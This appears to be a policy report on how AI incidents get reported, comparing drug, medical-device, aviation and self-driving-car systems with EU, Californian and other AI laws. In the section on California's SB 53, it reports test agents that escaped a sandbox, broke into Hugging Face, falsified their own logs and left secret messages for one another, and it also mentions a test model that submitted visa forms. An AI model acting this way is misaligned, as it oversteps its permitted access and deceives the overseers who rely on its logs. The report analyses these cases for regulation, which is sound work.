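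Reporting rates vary widely around the average. The 2022 review *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, in which only 4% reached the national programme. At one Australian centre, staff had reported 71.6% of severe skin reactions. Estimates of the true number of cases that multiply reports by a standard factor could therefore be wrong by a factor of 18, even for similar reactions.

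Underreporting makes trends unreliable unless it stays constant. *Why are there deadly drugs?* (2015) notes that the number of serious reactions reported to the FDA rose 2.6-fold between 1998 and 2005, four times as fast as outpatient prescriptions. The rise may mean that drugs became more dangerous or that doctors became more willing to report.

Some doctors and nurses don't report the drug reactions they see, and others don't recognise them. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Finland and Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives* (2022) surveyed 132 health professionals, and 38% admitted that they had not always reported suspected reactions. Of the 55 who had never reported one, 43 said they would have reported any they suspected, which implies that they had never noticed any. These staff were trained and their patients' prescriptions were on file, whereas a chatbot's users have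 no such training and their doctors may not know that they use one.

### AI in the medical device database

The FDA also runs MAUDE, a database of reports on medical devices. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that could cause either if they happened again. Hundreds of these devices now contain AI, so MAUDE is one of the few compulsory reporting systems that already cover AI.

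*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) found 943 reports linked to 823 AI devices from 2010 to 2023. Two products, a system for identifying microbes and a blood glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of them. The paper states that fewer than five devices accounted for over 98% of the reports, but in its own breakdown the four largest product types account for only 82%. Reports were highly concentrated by either figure, but MAUDE doesn't record how often a device is used, so nobody can tell whether those products were dangerous, widely used or made by companies that were unusually diligent about reporting.

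None of the reports gave the location of the event, 32% gave no date, and 73% did not specify whether the reporter was a health professional. Two reports recorded deaths, but the text of both indicated that the device was not responsible.

More complete forms would still miss some errors. Suppose a program gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease, and only 30 of them have it. The program is badly wrong, but no single patient's result proves it, since one in five people with an 80% chance should turn out healthy. Babic and colleagues point out that a system built around individual events can't detect such errors. It also has no category for a program that gradually becomes less accurate as its patients change.

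*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) checked whether reports gave warning of recalls. Of 903 AI devices, only 52 had any report in MAUDE. Companies had recalled 43 of the devices, and 22 of those had no report in MAUDE or in a collection of safety notices from 18 European countries. The researchers matched records by the names of devices and manufacturers, so they may have missed some. Even so, the absence of reports was poor evidence that a device was safe.

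A large number of reports can be just as hard to interpret. The TruDi Navigation System shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. The FDA received eight reports about the device in its first three years or so. The maker added AI in 2021, and by November 2025 the FDA had received at least 100 more, according to a Reuters investigation in the Sunday Times, *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026). At least ten people were reported injured, and two who had strokes are suing. The company that now owns TruDi says there is no credible evidence that the device or its AI caused any injury.

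The CDC could settle such a dispute about RotaShield by comparing vaccinated and unvaccinated infants. An investigator of TruDi would need to know how many operations surgeons performed with each version, and how often similar injuries happen when surgeons don't use it. Until somebody collects those figures, the jump from eight reports to 100 justifies an investigation but is only weak evidence that the AI is to blame.

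Even finding the relevant reports is slow. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes searches of several regulators' databases in which researchers had to screen records by hand because the databases have no codes for AI. In August 2026 the patient safety organisation ECRI opened its reporting network to AI errors, giving some hospitals another way to report them (Taylor, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*, 2026).

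### Immunity for pilots

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, and all 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which began soon afterwards, gives pilots and other aviation workers a reason to share such mistakes. They report to the space agency NASA, which has no power over their licences and removes their names before it passes anything on. If the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) learns of the mistake from another source, a pilot who reported it within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension. The protection does not cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations, and a pilot with another recent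 violation can't use it. The FAA gives up some chances to punish people in return for learning about errors it would probably never have discovered.

ASRS has received more than two million reports since 1975 and has revealed hazards that no other source had shown, according to Wei and Heim. The number of lives it has saved is much harder to estimate, because flying also became safer through more reliable engines, warnings of nearby ground and aircraft, better simulators and training that encourages junior crew to challenge the captain. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a partnership between the FAA and the industry, says fatality risk on US commercial flights fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. ASRS had already been running for more than 20 years by 1998, so it can't be the whole explanation. Its reports helped people find problems to fix, but nobody can calculate how much of the improvement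 came from them, because there is no comparable country with the same aircraft and no reporting system.

Aviation also shows that underreporting can be low. A study that Wei and Heim cite estimated that the FAA receives reports of 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife. At least ten other systems supplement the main reporting system, and air traffic staff alone supplied 7% of the reports and added details to another 7%. A bird strike is also easier to recognise than a drug reaction, and nobody has to admit a mistake to report one.

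### Compulsory crash reports for self-driving cars

Self-driving cars are the closest precedent for other AI because they are AI systems that companies must already report on. In June 2021 the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), issued a Standing General Order requiring carmakers and operators to report incidents. The order covers driverless cars and driver-assistance systems that a human must supervise, such as Tesla's Autopilot.

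A company has to report a qualifying crash if the system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before it. Without that rule, a company could attribute a crash to the driver if the system handed over control one second before impact. NHTSA publishes the reports, though companies can ask it to withhold parts they consider confidential.

An amendment that took effect in June 2025 relaxed the order.

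| Type of crash | Original order | After the 2025 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Serious crash, such as one with a death, a hospital visit or an injured pedestrian | Report within one day, with an update after ten | Report within five days |
| Minor crash of a driverless car | Monthly report, however small the damage | Monthly report if the damage probably exceeds $1,000 |
| Driver-assistance crash in which a car needs towing but nothing more serious happens | Report | No report |

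Losing reports of minor crashes is more worrying than the longer deadline, because minor crashes can reveal a fault before it hurts anyone. In May 2025 Waymo, the largest US operator of driverless taxis, recalled the software in 1,212 cars after 16 collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers, none of which injured anyone. Some collisions of that kind might now fall below the $1,000 reporting threshold.

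The order has never covered dangerous driving that doesn't end in a crash. In the autumn of 2025 the school district in Austin, Texas, used cameras on its buses to count at least 19 times that Waymo cars had illegally passed a stopped school bus. None of these incidents caused a crash, so NHTSA could not have found the pattern in the crash reports. Waymo recalled its software again that December.

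### What Cruise left out

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and tried to pull the car over, dragging the woman about 20 feet while she was trapped underneath.

Cruise reported the collision to NHTSA within a day, as required, but left the dragging out of both that report and the ten-day update. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to review its conduct, found that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the company met regulators on 3 October.

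Accounts of those meetings differ. According to Quinn Emanuel, Cruise staff intended to play the full video and let regulators see for themselves, but a poor internet connection interfered, and nobody from the company mentioned the dragging aloud. California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses driverless cars in the state, said the video it saw ended when the car first stopped. It learned about the dragging from another agency, asked for the full video and received it on 13 October. Eleven days later it suspended Cruise's driverless permits.

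Cruise later paid a $1.5 million penalty to NHTSA and a $500,000 criminal fine, and it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report. These sums were tiny for a business on which General Motors had spent more than $10 billion. Losing its permits did much more damage, and in December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service.

The legal duty to report made Cruise's omission an offence, though it did not prevent it. Regulators discovered the truth because several agencies were looking at the same crash, which had happened on a city street, and because they knew there was a video to ask for. Unlike that crash, a chatbot conversation usually has no outside witnesses.

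### Are Waymo's cars safer than human drivers?

In the latest comparison, Waymo reported that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 (*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, Fortune, November 2026).

In its published method for comparing its cars with human drivers, Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports it files with NHTSA. The human figures come from police records and mileage estimates for the cities where it operates, adjusted for the areas where its cars drive most. Waymo must report a crash with even a slight injury, while human drivers often don't call the police, so Waymo raises the human figure using a government estimate that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police.

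This correction is reasonable, but it favours Waymo. An 82% reduction means Waymo has 18 injury crashes where human drivers would have 100. If police recorded only 68 of those 100, Waymo's 18 are still 74% fewer than the recorded crashes alone. Assuming the latest figure includes the same correction, an error in the correction could change the size of Waymo's advantage but not remove it.

Outsiders can check some parts of the comparison better than others.

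| Part of the comparison | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|
| Waymo's crashes | Individual reports on NHTSA's website, which they can match to Waymo's own published list |
| Miles driven | Waymo's published totals; the federal order does not require mileage, though California collects some |
| Human crash rate | Police and mileage data, and the published method for adjusting them |
| Fault and near misses | Very little, since Waymo holds the video and sensor records |

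Waymo has also published in academic journals. A 2025 paper by its researchers, covering 56.7 million miles, found 85% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries. A separate study with the insurer Swiss Re compared insurance claims over 25.3 million miles and found 92% fewer injury claims. Claims are a useful check because they come from people seeking compensation rather than from Waymo's reports, although Waymo employees helped write the study.

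The evidence that Waymo's cars cause fewer injuries is therefore strong, even though most of it comes from the company. The evidence on deaths is much weaker. US drivers are involved in slightly more than one death per 100 million miles, so average driving would produce only about three deaths in 270 million miles, too few for a reliable comparison. The results also don't apply to other companies. Tesla has asked NHTSA to withhold the descriptions of many of its crashes, so outsiders often can't tell what its cars did.

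Waymo discloses its mileage voluntarily, and has a commercial reason to, because its results are good. A company with a worse record could file every crash report the law requires but withhold its mileage, and the public would be unable to calculate its crash rate. A reporting law for chatbots would have the same weakness if it did not require companies to report the number of conversations.

### Which conditions do chatbots and agents lack?

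Wei and Heim studied nine industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. Their rail example shows that copying a successful system does not guarantee that companies will join. The Federal Railroad Administration modelled a confidential reporting system on aviation's ASRS, and NASA runs both. Only 23 of about 800 US railroad companies joined, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. The FAA had involved the aviation industry early in the design of ASRS, and it runs some of its other voluntary programmes with labour unions.

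AI companies have almost no unions and compete intensely, so Wei and Heim doubt that a voluntary system would attract them. Pilots report to ASRS partly for immunity that protects their licences, but AI engineers don't need a licence, and a chatbot's users have done nothing that requires immunity. A government would have to offer them something else, such as protection from dismissal for engineers or help with a complaint for users.

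Compulsory reporting does not rely on volunteers. In one analysis that Wei and Heim cite, manufacturers acting under a legal duty supplied about 90% of the reports in the FDA's central database. Compulsory reporting may also make companies more careful. When US states required companies to report data breaches to the state attorney general, consumer complaints of identity theft fell by an average of 10.1%.

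But companies can evade a loosely written duty, as they did with breaches of encrypted data. When NHTSA's rules were vague about which documents on safety defects carmakers had to hand over, the companies gave confusing answers or denied that the defects concerned safety. One carmaker later recalled its cars for the same problems NHTSA had identified. A crash is fairly easy to define, but it is much harder to write a rule for deciding when a chatbot has made someone's depression worse.

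| What made reporting work | Example | Chatbots | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| An event that people recognise | Bird strikes, car crashes | Often absent, because harm can build up over months | Present for a break-in or deleted files, if someone notices |
| Evidence outside the company | Hospital records for RotaShield | Saved conversations, if the user kept them | Logs on the systems that the agent entered |
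| Known amount of use | Vaccine doses, Waymo's miles | Companies know the number of conversations | Companies know the number of runs |
| A normal rate to compare with | Intussusception before the vaccine | Unclear: a friend, a doctor or no advice at all | Human staff doing the same task |
| A product that stays the same | One vaccine formula | Frequent updates | Frequent updates, and different tools for each task |

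Judging by this comparison, reporting should work better for agents than for chatbots. An agent that enters a server or deletes a database acts at a particular time, and the victim may have a record of it, as Hugging Face did. Services Australia noticed nothing on its server, so these records help only if somebody examines them.

Pesticide incident reporting may be a better model for chatbots than aviation reporting, because the harm is spread among people who don't know one another and often don't know the cause. Farm workers, doctors, laboratories, poison control centres and state governments all contribute information about pesticides, and no single group reports most of the harm. For chatbots, the sources would include schools, crisis lines, emergency departments and family doctors, most of which would first have to start asking whether a chatbot was involved.

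## Which AI incidents must be reported by law, and which fall outside?

A few governments now require AI companies to report some incidents, but the duties in force are narrow. The American and European ones apply mainly to developers of the most advanced models. A much broader European duty has been enacted but is unlikely to produce any reports before December 2027.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Who reports | Deadline |
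|---|---|---|---|
| China's generative AI rules | In force since August 2023 | Companies that discover illegal content or illegal use | No fixed number of days |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | In force since August 2025 | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Developers of the most advanced models | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk |
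| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Adopted, but with no systems to apply to until December 2027 | Companies that supply "high-risk" AI systems | 2, 10 or 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | Adopted, starts in January 2027 | Large developers of the most advanced models | 72 hours |
| Australia's AI Standards | Proposed | Companies with the most advanced models that operate in Australia | "Rapid" |
| White House demand | Announced in October 2026, with no stated penalty | AI companies | None stated |
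| India's national database | Recommended in January 2026 | Public bodies, companies, researchers and civil society | None stated |

### Europe's broad duty

The EU's AI Act sorts AI systems by risk. High-risk systems include those that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a public benefit, and some that are part of regulated products such as medical devices. The Act calls the company that puts such a system on the market its *provider*. A provider may have built the system on another developer's model.

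Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, providers must report every serious incident to the market surveillance authority, which enforces product rules, in the country where it happened. As Sidhu and colleagues set out, an incident is serious if it leads directly or indirectly to any of the following:

- a death, or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
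- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Providers don't have to report near misses. If the Medicare breach had involved a high-risk system in Europe, the system's provider could probably have argued that it didn't have to report the breach.

The provider must report an incident as soon as it establishes that its system caused it, or that this is reasonably likely. The report is due at most 15 days after the provider, or in some cases the deployer, becomes aware of the incident. After a death, the limit is 10 days, and the provider must report as soon as it suspects a causal link. The limit is two days for incidents involving critical infrastructure and for a "widespread infringement", which draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) defines partly by how many countries it affects. An Irish company whose hiring tool unlawfully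 rejected applicants in France and Spain could fall under this rule. In every case, the provider may send an incomplete report first and the rest later.

Article 73 also protects some of the evidence. The provider must investigate, and must tell the authority before changing the system in any way that could affect a later inquiry into the cause. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures.

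This duty is unusually broad because it covers fundamental rights, and so includes harm that isn't physical, such as discrimination by a hiring tool. The rights provision will also be the hardest part to enforce. A company can recognise a death without legal advice, but before it reports a breach of rights it has to conclude that somebody broke the law, and it has a strong incentive not to reach that conclusion.

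Under Article 73, providers of AI in medical devices report only breaches of rights, because device regulators already collect reports of injuries. The same limit applies to some other systems whose providers have equivalent reporting duties. This spares companies from reporting twice, but one authority may learn that a diagnostic tool works badly for a minority group while another learns that it has injured patients.

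### The postponement

When the European Commission published its draft guidance in September 2025, it expected the reporting rules to apply from August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the timetable in July 2026. The requirements for high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Legislators said the main reasons were delays in technical standards and in the national authorities meant to enforce the rules.

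Article 73 formally began to apply on 2 August 2026, because the Omnibus did not postpone it. But the article covers only high-risk systems, and the EU did postpone the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. The most natural reading is that no provider has to report under Article 73 before December 2027.

Many systems will be exempt for longer. If a company puts a recruitment tool on the market in November 2027, it can keep selling the same tool after December without complying, unless it significantly changes the design. Software companies update their products often, so this exemption may not last long, but it gives them a reason to launch early and to describe later changes as minor. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if nobody changes them. A benefits agency could run an old system for almost four more years before its provider has to report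 anything.

The Omnibus also strengthened the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI. Reports of serious incidents will go to the Office instead of a national authority in most cases where one company built both the model and the product, or where the AI is part of a very large online platform. The Office can order these companies to preserve data and give it access to their systems, and can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover. These powers could help an investigator preserve a conversation that a company was about to delete, but the Office would first have to know that something had gone wrong.

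### The duty on the largest models

Since August 2025, a separate European duty has applied to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the most capable models, whose failures could affect the whole EU market. Article 55 requires their developers to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. According to the law firm Cooley, the Omnibus did not change this duty. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers in August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026).

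The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which developers can sign to show that they comply with Article 55, sets deadlines in days, which the article itself does not. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Cybersecurity breaches include cyberattacks and the theft of a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. After the first report, signatories must update the AI Office at least every four weeks until they have resolved the incident, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

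Signatories to the Code also agree to look for incidents in police and media reports, social media and incident databases, and to make it easier for users and for companies that build on their models to report problems. This should reduce the risk that harm goes unreported because the developer never notices it. But the deadlines still start only when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved.

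OpenAI had recorded the Medicare breach by 12 August 2026. If the breach counted as serious, the five-day limit would have required a report by 17 August, 24 days before OpenAI emailed Services Australia. But that report would have gone to Brussels, and the Code does not require a developer to tell the victim. OpenAI could also have argued that Article 55 did not apply to an internal model. The Code refers to incidents across a model's lifecycle, but it is voluntary. The Act's definition of a serious incident does not mention cyberattacks by name.

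The public would probably not have heard either. Developers that sign the Code agree to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports where these are needed to manage systemic risk, but not their incident reports.

### California's four kinds of critical safety incident

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of "frontier" models, which the statute defines by the enormous amount of computation used to train them: more than 10²⁶ operations. They must report four kinds of "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services:

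1. **Weights:** someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. **Catastrophe:** harm results from a catastrophic risk. The statute sets the bar at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
3. **Loss of control:** the developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
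4. **Deception:** a frontier model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

The law, as published on Counsel Stack, gives a developer 15 days from discovering an incident to report it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

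Members of the public may also report incidents, which few other AI laws allow. They give the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. An outsider will rarely know about internal use and may struggle to judge whether an incident qualifies. The Office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's.

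All developers' incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, as are employees' reports under the state's whistleblower rules. The Office or the attorney general may pass them to the governor, legislators, the federal government or other state agencies. From 1 January 2027, the Office must produce an annual report for the governor and the legislature, with anonymised totals and without trade secrets or anything that would endanger security. Few companies build frontier models, so a description detailed enough to be useful might identify the company, and the first report may therefore contain little more than numbers.

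Those numbers could be very small. At a hearing on 10 August, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said that none of the frontier companies had met the law's thresholds when it passed, and that it was unclear whether anyone was complying (Mission Local, 2026). A report of zero incidents might mean that nothing serious happened, that companies did not report serious incidents, or that the law's definition excluded them.

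The maximum penalty is also low, at $1 million per violation. In the earlier example, reporting was cheaper only if the fine exceeded $20 million.

### Why the Hugging Face break-in did not count

At the same hearing, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said the break-in by OpenAI's agents "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. The break-in does not fit any of the four definitions, though one could be read to include it.

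One category of reportable incident covers access to a frontier model's weights, but only if someone was also killed or injured. The agents took credentials and reached internal datasets at Hugging Face. Nobody was hurt, so the break-in would not have qualified even if the agents had stolen a model.

**Catastrophe.** There is no evidence of damage anywhere near $1 billion.

**Loss of control.** OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated test environment, reached the internet and attacked another company. This was a clear loss of control, but again there was no death or injury, so OpenAI had no duty to report it under this category.

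**Deception** is the only category that requires no harm. The agents tampered with their own logs and, Mission Local reports, left secret messages for one another. Falsifying logs looks a lot like deceiving a developer to subvert its monitoring.

The statute's exception for evaluations covers only those designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour. It may not apply here, because OpenAI designed its test to measure how well the models could hack and had not asked them to falsify records or leave the test environment. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, however, reports that the law expressly excludes this kind of evaluation.

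The state's better argument is that the behaviour did not demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". The agents were trying to cheat on a test, and what they did to Hugging Face was far from a catastrophe. But agents that can break out, coordinate and hide their tracks could do much more damage with a different goal. The law doesn't say how large an increase in risk is material, so a developer that doesn't want to report an incident can usually find a reason not to.

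Snow also spoke 16 days before METR and Redwood published their analysis, and it is unclear how much he knew about the falsified logs at the time. The Office later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That aim is reasonable, since an office that received every minor security alert would soon stop reading them, but the first publicly known attack of this kind does not seem minor.

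The larger problem is that the developer normally applies the definition in private, and the state hears about an incident only if the developer decides that it qualifies. In this case, OpenAI had already published the basic facts, so a state official could compare them with the law.

### Proposals to change the law

The break-in led some people, including OpenAI's leaders, to call for strengthening SB 53. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, told KQED that it was still strong but the work was not finished. A spokesperson for Governor Gavin Newsom told Mission Local that SB 53 was meant to be updated as threats evolved.

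Some of the proposals go back to SB 1047, an earlier Wiener bill that OpenAI opposed and Newsom vetoed in 2024. It would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down. Wiener believes it would also have covered the break-in. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI argues that it would have let the state start requiring audits and steps to prevent a loss of control.

Audits might well have helped, but legislators could close the reporting gap more simply by removing the words about death and bodily injury from the loss-of-control category. Without those words, the break-in would have qualified. Legislators would then need another limit, such as access to someone else's system, to exclude trivial failures inside a company's own test environment.

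New York's RAISE Act will not close this gap. An earlier version tied reporting to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, but the final version uses California's definition, according to Sidhu and colleagues. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law in December 2025. From January 2027, it will give large developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. State officials will learn sooner about the same few incidents, which probably would not have included the Hugging Face break-in.

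### The US federal government

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI. Companies must report some incidents under older rules for particular products, such as medical devices and self-driving cars, but these rules don't cover general-purpose chatbots or agents. Members of Congress introduced an AI Incident Reporting Act in June 2026, but it has not become law.

In October the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on AI, declared that companies must report and fix security incidents involving their models. It called this a national security duty, not a voluntary step, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, which relays reporting by Axios. The reporting mentions no penalty or means of checking compliance. A company that values its relationship with the White House may well obey, but the statement gives a court little to enforce.

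The demand came after Anthropic disclosed that its test model had submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's website. The applications had not been processed, and a department official said the model had not compromised any of the department's systems. Anthropic told the department what had happened and published a report on several incidents, but the report did not name the systems involved.

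Current laws probably did not require Anthropic to report the incident. Nobody was injured, so it would not have met three of California's four definitions. The fourth involves an attempt to deceive the developer, and filling in a public form by mistake is not such an attempt. Twenty unprocessed forms would also be hard to classify as serious harm under European law. A government that wants to hear about such near misses would need a law that requires companies to report them, with a definition closer to what the task force demanded than to those in SB 53.

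KQED points out that California requires companies to disclose when hackers have breached their data, but no comparable law requires a developer to tell the public that its model has escaped and attacked someone. A company hacked by an AI model may therefore have to disclose more than the model's developer.

### Australia, India and China

Australia's proposed law comes closest to filling that gap. After the review of the Medicare breach, ministers said developers of frontier models would have to disclose rogue behaviour quickly, allow independent evaluation of their models and keep them secure throughout development, according to iTnews. A new regulator could impose significant penalties. The rules would apply to every frontier company that wants to operate in Australia, which gives the government some leverage over American developers.

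Whether the law would have made OpenAI disclose the breach sooner depends on details the ministers have not publicly settled. "Rapid" could mean two days or 15, and the period could start when the agent enters a server, when the company notices or when it finishes its investigation. OpenAI was slow to notice the breach, so the starting point matters more than the number of days.

Australia's Department of Home Affairs has also ordered a stocktake of government systems by March 2027, to find faulty settings that AI agents could exploit. This usefully complements reporting because it doesn't depend on a developer noticing a problem.

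India is considering a much broader record. In January 2026, a white paper from the office of the government's Principal Scientific Adviser recommended a national database of safety failures, biased outcomes, security breaches and misuse, according to *Govt should consider national database for AI incidents* (Aryan, 2026). Public bodies, companies, researchers and civil society groups would submit reports, so the database could include harm that developers never see. The white paper also favours voluntary measures by industry as preparation for later requirements. If reporting were voluntary too, the database would probably receive more reports from researchers and campaigners than from companies that want to hide incidents.

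China already has compulsory reporting, though mainly for a different purpose. Under its 2023 rules on generative AI, a company that discovers illegal content must stop it, correct the model and report to the authorities. It must also report users it finds using the service for illegal activities. Illegal content in China includes much political speech, so these reports serve censorship as well as safety. Separate cybersecurity rules, in force since November 2025, require organisations that run computer networks to report serious incidents, in most cases within four hours. The duty falls on the organisation whose network is affected, so an intrusion would be reported only if the victim noticed it.

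### Who would learn of four common harms?

**A suicide after conversations with a chatbot** is likely to be reported in Europe only if the chatbot runs on one of the most capable models and its developer learns that the model may have contributed to the death. Chatbots and AI companions there generally face only transparency duties, such as telling users that they are talking to a machine, according to the European Commission. When the Commission was preparing the AI Act, the estimate was that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements. In California, SB 53 probably doesn't apply, because a chatbot that encourages suicide has not obviously escaped its developer's control. From July 2027, another California law, SB 243, will require companion chatbot companies to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services, but those figures won't show how many users died.

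Article 73 should eventually cover some wrongful benefit decisions. A system that discriminates against disabled claimants may breach fundamental rights, while one that miscalculates a claimant's income may not, even if the claimants lose the same amount.

European law requires companies whose AI generates realistic audio to mark it as artificial, but a criminal who uses a cloned voice for fraud can remove the mark or use a tool that never added one. The company that made the tool usually doesn't know about the fraud. The victim may tell the police, who will record the fraud but perhaps not that AI was used.

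An intrusion by an AI agent is the kind of incident that developers are most likely to know about and that governments have paid the most attention to since the summer of 2026. Even so, California's reporting duty does not apply to most intrusions that injure nobody.

| Harm | Who must be told now | What later or proposed rules would add | Would the public find out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide after using a chatbot | The EU AI Office, if one of the most capable models was involved and its developer knows | Yearly counts of crisis referrals in California from July 2027 | Probably only from a lawsuit, an inquest or the press |
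| Wrongful benefit decision | Nobody, under the AI incident laws described here | EU authorities from December 2027 if the decision breaches fundamental rights, or by August 2030 for older public systems; possibly India's database | Unlikely, unless many claimants complain |
| Voice-clone fraud | Chinese authorities, if the AI company discovers it | Possibly India's database | As part of general fraud figures, often with no mention of AI |
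| Agent's intrusion with no injuries | The EU AI Office, if the breach is serious and Article 55 covers the model; the White House also demands a report | Australia's regulator, if parliament passes the proposed law | Only if the developer, the victim or a government chooses to publish |

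## How can counts of incidents be turned into estimates of risk?

A new reporting law would probably make AI look more dangerous at first, because the government would start to hear about harm that was already happening. The number of reports depends on three things:

reports = exposure × harm per use × chance that someone reports a harm

*Exposure* is the number of opportunities for a harm to occur, such as miles driven or conversations held. A regulator needs to know the harm per use to find out whether a product has become more dangerous. To calculate that from reports, the regulator has to estimate the other two quantities.

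Suppose an office receives 150 reports of harm from a chatbot's medical advice one year and 600 the next. Meanwhile, use of the chatbot triples, and a publicity campaign doubles the chance that a victim reports the harm.

| | First year | Second year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations about health | 10 million | 30 million | × 3 |
| Harms per 10,000 conversations | 3 | 2 | × 0.67 |
| Total harms | 3,000 | 6,000 | × 2 |
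| Chance of a report | 5% | 10% | × 2 |
| Reports | 150 | 600 | × 4 |

Harm per use has changed by a factor of 4 ÷ (3 × 2) = 2/3, so it has fallen by a third even though reports have quadrupled. Total harm has still doubled, because people use the chatbot three times as much.

If the chance of a report had stayed at 5%, the same 600 reports would mean that harm per use had risen by a third. Harm per use fell only if the chance in the second year was above about 6.7%. An official who can't tell 5% from 7% therefore can't tell whether the chatbot is becoming safer.

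The chance that an incident is reported also differs between companies, so a company that monitors its products closely can appear less safe than one that doesn't. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, warns on its crash data page, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, that a carmaker whose cars transmit data automatically may report more crashes than one that has to wait for customers to call. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* similarly notes that the number of accounts Anthropic bans for misuse partly reflects how much the company invests in detection.

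### Finding a denominator

Calculating a rate of harm requires dividing the number of harms by a denominator, which is the amount of exposure. *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) calls the lack of a denominator the most important unsolved measurement challenge in the field. It treats self-driving cars as the one kind of AI that largely avoids this problem, because crashes are visible and miles are easy to count.

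That is mostly right, but NHTSA does not require companies to report mileage, so in April the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group, asked it to require monthly mileage figures for each location. In its letter, IIHS (2026) also described how hard it was to match the crashes to those of human drivers. It excluded 25% of the crash records it studied because, for example, a person was driving or there had been no crash. Of the rest, 78% were less serious than the crashes people usually report to the police, which left about 17 usable records in every 100.

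Even when both crashes and miles driven are counted, a change in the reporting rules can distort the trend in the crash rate. Mengesha and colleagues counted 537 reported crashes of self-driving cars in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. They used industry totals and Waymo's announcements to estimate that the cars drove about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025. On these figures, the rate fell from 9.4 crashes per million miles to about 5.5.

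But NHTSA's amendment of June 2025 exempted the most minor driverless-car crashes from reporting. At the 2024 rate, companies would have reported about 1,760 crashes in 2025, so the new rule would have had to exclude about 740 to explain the whole fall. That could be as many as three-quarters of the crashes in the months when the rule applied. This is a large share, although the IIHS figures suggest that most reported crashes are very minor. The cars probably did become safer per mile, but by less than the raw figures suggest.

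Deepfakes have no standard measure of exposure like miles driven. An analyst could count the fake videos people make, the people who see them or the situations in which a fake could do damage, but nobody records any of these. Almost all large employers use hiring tools, and Santoro cites an estimate that 99% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track job applications. But calculating a discrimination rate would require the number of individual decisions that AI influenced, which neither employers nor software companies have to disclose.

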